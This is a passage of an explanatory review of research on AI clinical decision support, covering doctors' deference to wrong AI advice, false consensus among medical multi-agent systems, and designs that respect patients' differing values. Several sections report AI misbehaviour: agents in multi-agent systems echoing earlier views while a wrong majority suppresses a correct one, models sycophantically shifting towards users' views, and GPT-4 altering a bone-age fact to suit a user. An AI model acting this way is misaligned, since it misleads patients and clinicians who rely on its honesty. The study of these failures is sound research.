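Deferring to AI advice is most clearly dangerous when the advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

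| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare good advice with bad, so they don't show how often bad advice changed a judgement that would otherwise have been right. An error rate of 12 in 40 is also high for a product that a hospital would buy. Still, even very experienced radiologists were wrong in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

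In interviews for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026), 17 of 22 participants worried about errors that an AI system presents confidently. One surgeon feared that "a junior doctor may not feel able to question it". Showing doctors the system's reasoning may not protect them from such errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), doctors who received a biased answer often stuck to their first diagnosis or did worse on a second attempt, and seeing the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect.

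### Wrong advice about treatment

It is often unclear what makes a treatment wrong, so researchers have to choose a standard. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) used the ratings of five specialists as their standard. The researchers gave 228 American intensive care doctors between four and six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the doctors chose among 14 to 16 plans that combined fluids with drugs to raise blood pressure.

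An AI model had used the records of similar patients to estimate the death rate under different plans. The researchers randomly assigned each doctor to receive one of three kinds of advice, and withheld it in one case per doctor.

| Advice | Doctors who chose a top-rated plan | Expected share if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended plan | 56.3% | 31.8% |
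| Two or three plans to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three plans to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The advice was often poor because the researchers had picked complex cases, where the model did worst. Doctors did not do significantly better or worse with any kind of advice than with none, but those who saw one recommended plan did significantly better than those who saw plans to avoid.

With a single recommendation, 26.8% of doctors chose the model's plan, compared with 8.0% of unaided doctors, and the shift was about as large for poor advice as for good. Many doctors moved only part of the way towards the recommended plan, which seems to have protected them. When the recommendation was poor, 38.8% chose a neighbouring plan, such as the same amount of fluid with one drug instead of several, compared with 25.5% of unaided doctors, a difference that could be due to chance. But under poor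 advice, the neighbouring plans were far more likely to be top-rated than those further away.

Clinicians in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) also adapted AI plans, often because a plan was more aggressive than their usual practice. A study that records only whether clinicians accepted or rejected the advice would miss these adaptations.

The five specialists rated the plans without seeing the AI's advice, but their ratings presumably reflect their values as well as their knowledge. They thought at least three plans per patient were likely to help. "Poor advice" therefore means advice that these five experts rated below the best, which is a weaker criticism than saying that an AI missed a cancer on a mammogram. The model ranked plans only by deaths in hospital, so it would treat two plans as equal if they saved equally many patients but one left more of them on dialysis.

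### Does advice make doctors more alike?

Giving every doctor the same advice can increase disagreement. Suppose that 60 of 100 doctors would choose plan A, 32 plan B and 8 plan C. Two doctors picked at random would agree about 47% of the time. If a system recommends C, and 12 supporters of A and 7 of B switch to it, the split becomes 48, 25 and 27, and two doctors would agree only about 37% of the time. This shift is about as large as the shift towards the recommended plan in the sepsis trial. Advice reduces disagreement most reliably when many doctors already favour the recommended plan.

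Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025) measured agreement directly in *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*. Nine clinicians chose radiation doses for eight patients with lung cancer, and eight clinicians did so for nine patients with liver cancer. They then saw an AI system's recommended dose, with estimates of benefit and harm, and could revise their own. They changed 57% of the lung doses and 47% of the liver doses.

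The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which here is roughly the share of the variation in doses that comes from differences between patients rather than between clinicians. It is 1 when all the clinicians give each patient the same dose. It rose from 0.10 to 0.20 for lung cancer and from 0.12 to 0.20 for liver cancer. Agreement remained very low, and the gains are uncertain because the study had so few patients. It also had no comparison group that reconsidered its doses without advice.

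Two of the nine lung cancer clinicians changed nothing. One of them wrote that several major trials had found no benefit from higher doses, which is a disagreement about facts. For most of the others, changing the dose also involved a trade-off, because a higher dose controls more tumours but harms more healthy tissue. About three-quarters of the changes for lung cancer increased both tumour control and harm to healthy tissue, while about three-quarters of those for liver cancer reduced both.

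Niraula and colleagues judged whether the new doses were better by multiplying the chance of controlling the tumour by the chance of avoiding complications. An 80% chance of control with a 20% risk of complications scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and a 70% chance with a 10% risk scores 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. A patient who feared complications more than the tumour could sensibly choose the second. The average improvement was only 0.001 for lung cancer and 0.006 for liver cancer. The clinicians agreed slightly more than before, but their decisions were not clearly better.

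Evidence from everyday care is mixed. In *Real-world implementation of AI-assisted starting gonadotropin dosing in routine ovarian stimulation* (2026), doctors who used an AI tool chose from a much narrower range of starting doses for fertility treatment than doctors who did not. The two groups differed in experience, so the tool may not explain the narrower range. The study detected no difference in births. The randomised trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) detected no change in specialists' notes or decisions.

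Patients can also bring AI advice to their doctors. Chen, Li and colleagues (*Directional AI Advice*, 2026) gave randomly chosen patients at a Chinese hospital access to a chatbot before they saw a doctor. Doctors then prescribed less for these patients and ordered more tests. The effects were larger among doctors who usually prescribed heavily, which would bring them closer to their colleagues. The patients were also less satisfied and less likely to follow the doctor's advice, so doctors may have become more alike while disagreeing more with their patients.

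Training may have a stronger effect than advice. In *Effect of AI-driven simulation integrated with virtual case-based training* (2026), junior eye doctors practised on AI-driven simulations for 12 weeks. Their agreement with an expert standard reached a median kappa of 0.93, compared with 0.52 after conventional training. The study was not randomised, and it treats greater uniformity among doctors as a goal, which is reasonable when the standard is right and the patient's preferences make no difference.

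IBM developed Watson for Oncology, a program that recommends cancer treatments, with specialists at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering. Alami, Lehoux and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Health Technology Assessment*, report that clinicians in some countries stopped using it because it reflected the way Americans treat cancer. A foreign hospital might reject such advice because it can't get a drug, because its patients want something else or because its doctors have not kept up with the evidence. Counting how often doctors agreed with the program would not distinguish these reasons. Any tool that makes doctors practice more alike needs a standard, and Alami and colleagues ask whether it should come from the lead clinician, the majority of clinicians or places with similar conditions.

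### False consensus among AI agents

Some developers have built a second opinion into the software through medical multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents play specialists, discuss a case and produce a joint answer. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested six such designs in 14,400 runs on medical questions and images with known answers. The discussions improved accuracy in some settings, but many systems scored lower than a single strong model.

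The researchers used another AI system to check the discussions for ten kinds of failure. It assessed whether the agents had examined the evidence and whether their reasons were compatible. It did not treat choosing the same answer as a failure in itself.

| Failure | Share of runs where it occurred at least once |
|---|---|
| An agent repeated earlier views instead of re-examining the evidence | 98.4% |
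| The final answer relied on an agent's role rather than on evidence | 28.8% |
| The system ignored contradictions between agents' reasons | 5.5% |
| A wrong majority suppressed a correct minority view | 5.1% |

The first figure is so high partly because one repetition was enough to count. When each check was counted separately, the rate was still 87%. Judged against medical experts, the checker missed few failures but reported somewhat too many, so the true rates may be a little lower.

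In one run, an agent began with the right answer to a pathology question but mistook a specimen label for a surgical clamp. The other agents built on this mistake, and the group unanimously chose a wrong answer. In another run, three specialist agents picked the same option using incompatible rules for staging cancer, and the agent that summarized the discussion described the conflict as a difference in terminology. A system asked to interpret a slide of cervical tissue recruited a radiologist, an internist and a surgeon, but no pathologist.

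Zhu and colleagues advise clinicians not to treat repeated agreement as a second opinion. They say another agent's support should count only if the agent has returned to the original material and has added evidence, identified something missing or challenged an unsupported claim. They want systems to show the votes, the reasons for dissent and any unresolved contradictions, and they recommend treating even a unanimous answer as a hypothesis for a human to check.

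This advice suits the questions they used, which had right answers and left out patients' preferences. Where there is no clear answer, disagreement can be useful information. *Artificial Intelligence for American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification* (2026) compared language models with anaesthetists who graded how ill patients were before surgery. The models disagreed with the anaesthetists' usual answer mostly in cases where the anaesthetists were divided.

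### What clinicians want a system to add

Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, analysed interviews from 2024 with eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts. Some participants saw little value in a system that reproduces a doctor's reasoning from the same information. They wanted it to add something new or reduce their uncertainty. Clinicians also wanted to know what to do with an output and how much weight to give it, whereas the experts tended to emphasise performance measures.

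If a man of 80 seemed unusually vigorous, one clinician would enter his age as 70 and see how the system's prediction changed. This may be a sensible correction if the system has no measure of fitness. But a doctor who already wants to give an aggressive treatment could do the same to get a favourable prediction, and would then appear to agree with the system.

Clinicians who want something new from a system have to accept that it will sometimes disagree with them. Accepting disagreement may be harder in practice than in an interview. Cardiologists interviewed for *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* (2026) said they would trust or rely on a system if it confirmed what they already thought.

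## Designing decision support for people whose values differ

A system that only confirms what its users already think adds little, but one that applies the same value weights to everyone will give many patients the wrong advice. Researchers have proposed letting patients set the weights, publishing the weights a system already uses, showing several answers, and building a range of acceptable approaches into a system's training. Most of these proposals have had little testing, and they address different kinds of disagreement.

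### Letting the patient set the threshold

In *Computer knows best?*, McDougall (2019) uses IBM's cancer program, Watson for Oncology, to argue that fixed and hidden value judgements in software could return medicine to paternalism. In an example from *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence*, a program might rank treatments by how long patients live when the patient would rather have less pain. McDougall wants "value-flexible" systems that respond to each patient's goals and help doctors discuss them.

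Birch, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values*, make a similar case for diagnostic software. Such a program typically estimates the probability that a spot on a scan is cancer and recommends follow-up above a cut-off, which programmers have often chosen. The doctor sees neither the probability nor the cut-off. The program could instead ask about the patient's attitude to risk and set a personal cut-off, or it could give the doctor the probability and let doctor and patient choose the cut-off. Birch and colleagues prefer to give the doctor the probability. According to Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), patients in focus groups at Stanford and Washington University also preferred this and rejected the two designs that leave the doctor out.

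One risk estimate can lead to three recommendations. In an invented example, Helen, Ivan and Joyce each have a spot on the lung, and a program estimates a 20% chance of cancer for all three. A surgeon could remove the spot now, take a biopsy first, or wait and repeat the scan. The biopsy misses a fifth of cancers and never gives a false alarm. Among 100 such patients, operating on everyone would mean 80 unnecessary operations. A biopsy for everyone would mean 100 biopsies and 4 cancers found late, and waiting with everyone would mean 20 cancers found late.

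All three patients count an unnecessary operation as 1 unit of harm and a biopsy as 0.2. They differ only in how bad they think a late diagnosis would be.

| Patient | Harm of a late diagnosis | Operate | Biopsy | Watch | Least harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen | 20 | 80 | 20 + 4 × 20 = 100 | 20 × 20 = 400 | Operate |
| Ivan | 5 | 80 | 20 + 4 × 5 = 40 | 20 × 5 = 100 | Biopsy |
| Joyce | 1 | 80 | 20 + 4 × 1 = 24 | 20 × 1 = 20 | Watch |

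A program with one built-in weighting would give all three patients the same advice, which would suit only one of them. But their values affect the best choice only within a certain range of risk. If the chance of cancer were 1%, all three should watch, and if it were 70%, all three should have the operation. A program could use this calculation to determine when to ask patients about their values.

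Predictions depend partly on values, because somebody has to choose which outcomes to predict. If the program never estimates how breathless people are after lung surgery, Joyce can't give breathlessness any weight. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* recommends comparing options on the same outcomes, given as absolute frequencies over a stated period. It also warns against inferring a patient's values from demographic data or hiding value judgements in the order of the options.

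The evidence for patient-set thresholds is indirect. Trials of decision aids suggest that helping people clarify their values leads to choices that fit those values better. Software that calculates a personal threshold goes further than these aids and depends on weights that people find hard to state. No questionnaire is precise enough to tell whether Joyce puts the harm of a late diagnosis at 1 or 1.3, but at 1.3 the calculation would have favored the biopsy.

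Stanford HAI suggests asking patients whether they would rather risk surgical complications to treat a benign tumour than risk missing a cancerous one. The answer shows which way a patient leans, but not how strongly. The article also gives the example of a 90% threshold for a patient who is averse to treatment. Under the threshold formula, that patient would have to consider an unnecessary procedure nine times as bad as a missed cancer, and few people do. A program that turns vague answers into exact thresholds could therefore misrepresent a patient's values while appearing to respect them. It would be safer for the program to report when two plans are nearly tied, so the doctor knows to discuss the choice with the patient.

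### Labelling a model's values

*The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI*, the 2026 paper led by Kohane, proposes a "Values In the Model" label for clinical AI systems, which Basu compares to the nutrition label on food. For a 60-year-old man with lower back pain, a hospital that charges for each service might run a system that recommends an MRI scan, while an insurer's system recommends physiotherapy and waiting. Doctors could defend either recommendation, but the patient can't see that the first earns the hospital money and the second saves the insurer money.

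The developer would have to disclose on the label any deliberate tuning, for instance towards more procedures. The rest of the label would come from testing the system on a library of cases in which values conflict. Patients, clinicians, insurers and others would answer the same cases, so a buyer could see whether a model's choices match those of most patients or of most insurers. The label would also separate values about money and resources from values about an individual's care.

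A label discloses hidden incentives and defaults, which lets people know that a disagreement exists but doesn't settle it. Basu's experiment gives an early example of what a label might contain and a reason to keep it specific. GPT-5.2's recommendations scored 4 out of 5 for aggressiveness in the heart case and 3 in the cancer case, so a single overall score would have misdescribed both. The experiment had only one patient per specialty, which is far too little data for a real label.

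Labels would also go out of date whenever a developer replaced or updated its model. A hospital can change a model's behaviour through the standing instructions it gives the model, without changing the model itself. Basu reports that the group behind the proposal knew of no organisation with the mix of expertise needed to run the scheme. Even an accurate label would mostly help whoever buys the system, which could be a hospital looking for a model that respects patients' wishes or an insurer looking for the one most likely to refuse.

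### Showing more than one view

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model could be pluralistic. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. (The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time.) A steerable model gives the answer that follows from a value or perspective the user specifies. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some reference population would.

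For George, who would rather live with urinary symptoms than risk sexual dysfunction, an Overton-pluralistic model would describe both surgery and waiting. A steerable model would recommend waiting once given his priorities. A distributional model would serve him badly. Suppose 72% of men in his position would choose to wait and 28% would choose surgery. Recommending the two at random in those proportions would match a man's own choice 0.72² + 0.28² ≈ 60% of the time, while recommending waiting to everyone would match it 72% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues mainly recommend distributional pluralism for simulating populations or trying out surveys. So an individual patient may lose nothing when a model fails to reproduce doctors' disagreements, as the models in VALUEPRISM did.

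An Overton-pluralistic model needs a limit on which answers count as reasonable. If the limit is too loose, patients get false balance, with a discredited treatment listed beside a proven one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest showing how much support each answer has. With steerable models, someone has to decide which values a user may choose, and broad categories turn into stereotypes. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asks developers to state whose judgements they are trying to represent, and identifies an opportunity for models that show the range of views within a group. Such a model could show a doctor that elderly Korean Americans are divided about hearing a terminal diagnosis, which is more useful than a single supposedly Korean view.

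Researchers have tested all three kinds of pluralism on health questions with a benchmark called VITAL. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) reports that it has 13,601 situations that involve values and 5,245 multiple-choice questions. In the original experiments, described in *VITAL* (2025), simply prompting a model covered more of the relevant values than pooling answers from several specially trained models. *VISPA* (2026) reports better coverage from adjusting a model's internal activity to favour selected values. In these tests, software checks which values a reply expresses. But a model can mention a patient's values without acting on them, as Basu's often did, so good coverage doesn't show that a patient would choose better.

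Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that a model that adapts to each user may look pluralistic across a million conversations, even though each user hears only their own opinion back. They want models to say when a view is partial, point out conflicts with other reasonable views, and change position only for good reasons. In their small test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o often moved towards the user's view on contested questions without good grounds.

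This criticism applies only partly to medicine. If George says he would hate to lose sexual function, the model should change its advice, and he doesn't need to justify his preference. The model should not change its advice if he insists that the operation never causes that loss, or if his son is the one asking and wants whatever is least trouble.

### Panels of models

MEDLEY, a prototype from Sweden, sends the same case to more than 30 language models and reports where they disagree. In *Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY*, Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane (2025) classify a diagnosis as primary if at least 30% of models propose it, alternative if 10–29% do, and minority if fewer do. In an interview with Karolinska Institutet, *A new paradigm for medical AI* (2026), Abtahi says the clinician would at first see only the consensus and how uncertain it is, and could open the other diagnoses on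 request.

The panel deals mainly with disagreement about facts. A minority diagnosis is a hypothesis that a blood test or scan might confirm, and nobody should choose it because it suits their values. Minority diagnoses could be valuable for rare diseases, which a single model might miss.

The prototype's results are hard to interpret. Abtahi and colleagues report that between 48% and 95% of models agreed on the leading diagnosis across 12 invented cases. But their results list post-traumatic stress disorder as the leading diagnosis for a case of Wilson's disease, with 90% agreement, and an inherited blood disorder for a case of autoimmune encephalitis, with 85%. Either some rows are mixed up or the models agreed on wrong answers.

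Abtahi and colleagues also hope that models from different regions will recognise different diseases. They imagine a patient whose familial Mediterranean fever only a regional model recognises. When they gave the panel an actual test case of the disease, 63% of the models named it. The European models mentioned it less often than the American ones, so a model's country of origin is evidently a poor guide to which diseases it will recognise.

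Hiding minority diagnoses until someone asks for them keeps the screen simple. In one case the panel produced 58 alternatives, more than any doctor could investigate. But Abtahi says routine cases with high agreement would get a streamlined display, and discussions among AI agents have shown that a group can agree on a wrong answer. If most of the models learned from similar text, a doctor might see little dissent in some of the cases where she most needed to see it. Abtahi acknowledges that MEDLEY still needs trials against single models and unaided clinicians.

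A panel could also show different ways to weigh the same facts, but variety alone wouldn't make it representative. The models in VALUEPRISM varied, yet they all gave autonomy less weight than the physician panel did.

### A clinical constitution

Some developers train models on a "constitution", a written statement of the values a model should follow. Typically, a second model compares possible replies and picks the one that better fits the document, and training then rewards replies like it. Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026), in *Alignment Plausibility*, propose a constitution for clinical AI, with mental health as their main example. They argue that existing constitutions are too general for this work, because telling a model to be helpful doesn't teach it to withhold reassurance that would reinforce an anxious person's avoidance.

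Their constitution would set a minimum standard for every system and permit a range of therapeutic approaches above it. Clinicians and people who have experienced the conditions concerned would help to write it. Like the dissensus rule, it suits disagreements between competent professionals. Writing the values down also lets patients and regulators challenge them.

Williams and colleagues present an argument and haven't tested such a constitution. They say its main technical weakness is that the model that judges the replies may misread the document. The trained model learns from those judgements, so even a well-written constitution could lose much of its meaning during training. They therefore want regulators to examine the written values, the training and the monitoring after release together. In *MedConstBench*, a hospital policy with an instruction to do no harm made most models' answers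 worse on autonomy, which is another reason for caution.

The minimum standard is also more contentious than it looks. Williams and colleagues would put long-term wellbeing ahead of immediate reassurance. That makes sense for someone with an anxiety disorder, but a woman with two weeks to live might reasonably prefer the reassurance. A constitution for all of medicine would therefore need a less demanding minimum standard than one for psychotherapy.

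### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

If a patient is unconscious, no one can ask her how she weighs different outcomes. Basu mentions a proposal by Earp and colleagues for a "personalized patient preference predictor", which would use information about a particular person, perhaps her medical records, past decisions or writing, to estimate what she would choose. The disagreement here is about what this patient would have wanted, which is a fact about her values.

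Relatives predict patients' answers correctly about 68% of the time, so a predictor doesn't need to be very accurate to do better. Suppose a predictor were right 75% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and its errors were independent of the relative's. The two would agree in 59% of cases, and their shared answer would be right 86% of the time. In the other 41% of cases, the predictor would be right only 59% of the time. Agreement could therefore reassure a hesitant relative, while disagreement would be a reason to talk further but a poor reason to overrule the relative.

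These figures are optimistic, because the daughter and the software would draw on much of the same history. Medical records also describe what happened to a patient better than what she wanted. If her doctors always recommended intensive treatment and she usually went along, a predictor might learn the doctors' habits and present them as her values. A researcher could test for this by asking people about hypothetical illnesses and comparing their answers with the predictions, but people's answers change over time. Some patients would also prefer that their family decide, regardless of what the software predicts.

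### Designing for disagreement that lasts

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) give a broader argument for designs of this kind. They think much work on AI safety relies on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational people with enough time and information, and without bias or coercion, would eventually agree on one set of values. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace and still have a consistent geometry. In their view, societies hold together through courts, customs and negotiation, without a shared goal. They had set out this theory at length in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024).

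Deep disagreements often survive education and debate. This is weak evidence about what ideal reasoners would conclude, since nobody has ever observed any. But designers of medical software don't need to settle whether humanity would eventually agree about such choices, because Helen and Joyce have to decide about their lungs this month either way.

Leibo and colleagues recommend giving AI systems more information about their setting, letting communities adapt them, updating them through continual feedback, and dividing control among users, developers and regulators. Information about the setting would help a medical system, which should respond differently to a patient, her son and her insurer. Continual feedback is riskier. If Morrisville's doctors had been rating an AI system's advice in 1970, it would probably have learned to recommend more tonsillectomies.

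Leibo and colleagues also reject any sharp line between fact and opinion, because standards of evidence vary between cultures too. Medicine can't fully accept that view. Whether a lung contains cancer doesn't depend on local custom, and evidence changed the Morrisville doctors' minds. But they do distinguish disputes that better information might resolve from those that stem from incompatible values, and a clinical system can use that distinction without adopting the rest of Leibo and colleagues' philosophy.

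They also think there should be limits. A developer could keep basic safeguards in a general model while others adapt it for particular uses. For medicine, the worked example suggests where to set those limits. Helen may change how much a late diagnosis matters, but neither she, her surgeon nor her insurer should be able to change the 20%. A fixed core would prevent a system from altering the facts to suit whoever is using it, as GPT-4 did with the short boy's bone age. It could also require the system to disclose whose weights it is applying, protect confidentiality and respect a competent patient's refusal.

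Any such core imposes somebody's values. Leibo and colleagues themselves warn that supposedly neutral principles carry their designers' assumptions. A rule that every patient must hear her diagnosis would override patients who would rather leave that to their family. Requiring the system to find out how much each patient wants to know would exclude fewer people. The core is easiest to defend when it is this narrow and its designers publish it.

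### Insurers, conversation and workload

Whoever sets the weights can change the recommendation without changing any risk estimate. If an insurer quietly doubled the weight on unnecessary surgery in Helen's calculation, operating would score 160 and a biopsy 100, so the system would recommend the biopsy, and the recommendation would look just as scientific. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, expect AI to decide who gets which treatment in managed care, and for how long. An insurer may need rules about what it will pay for, but the system should present them as coverage rules and show Helen's own result beside them.

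Software may also replace the conversation it is supposed to support. In *Data over dialogue*, Hatherley (2023) argues that AI is more likely to weaken trust and communication between doctors and patients than to improve them. AI might give doctors more time to talk, but Sparrow and Hatherley expect many hospitals to use the saved time to see more patients, though a hospital could decide otherwise. Even then, doctors who have Joyce's answers on a form may feel less need to ask her anything. She might have ticked a box about avoiding surgery because her brother died during an operation, and a doctor who learned that could explain how her own risk differs from his.

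Extra views take time to read. In *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) object to AI tools that present ready-made conclusions, which compete with the doctor's judgement, and note that clinicians often ignore tools that are slow or mentally demanding. Showing five conclusions could therefore be worse than showing one. A system can limit the burden by showing alternatives only where a plausible change in the weights or in an uncertain estimate would change the plan. It would usually show one option for a broken hip, and it would show three for Helen, Ivan and Joyce.

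### Which disagreements to reduce

Sokol and colleagues want AI to make decisions more consistent by reducing noise and the effects of cognitive bias. As a general aim, this conflicts with preserving disagreement, but a system that preserved every difference between doctors would also preserve their mistakes. Distinguishing between the sources of disagreement mostly resolves the conflict.

| Source of disagreement | What the system should do |
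|---|---|
| One person lacks a test result or part of the history | Reduce it by showing everyone the same information |
| Doctors misread good evidence | Reduce it by showing the evidence |
| The evidence is poor | Show the uncertainty and leave several estimates standing |
| The same doctor decides differently on different days | Reduce it by flagging the inconsistency |
| Surgeons differ in skill | Use each surgeon's own results and suggest referral where it would help |
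| Someone gains or loses money | Disclose it and keep it out of the advice about what is best for the patient |
| Patients weigh outcomes differently | Leave it standing and fit the advice to each patient |
| Doctors weigh outcomes differently | Leave their opinions standing, but use the patient's weights |
| Patients compete for scarce resources | Apply a public rule and show that it affected the result |

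A system could often identify the kind of disagreement by changing one input at a time. Suppose Ames thinks a patient has a 15% chance of disease, Cole thinks 5%, and both would treat above 10%. If the system puts Ames's estimate into Cole's calculation, Cole's answer changes to treatment, so the two should compare what they know about the patient. If instead they both estimated 15% and Cole's threshold were 20%, exchanging estimates would change nothing. They would then need to check whether they expect the same benefits and harms from the treatment and, if they do, ask the patient how much each one matters.

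This method fails when the patient has no weights to give, as with the Coopers' baby. A system could still estimate his chances with and without surgery, show which doctors would support each plan and why, and point out where they disagree about his prognosis. It could calculate a recommendation only by using someone else's values, and it should say whose they are.
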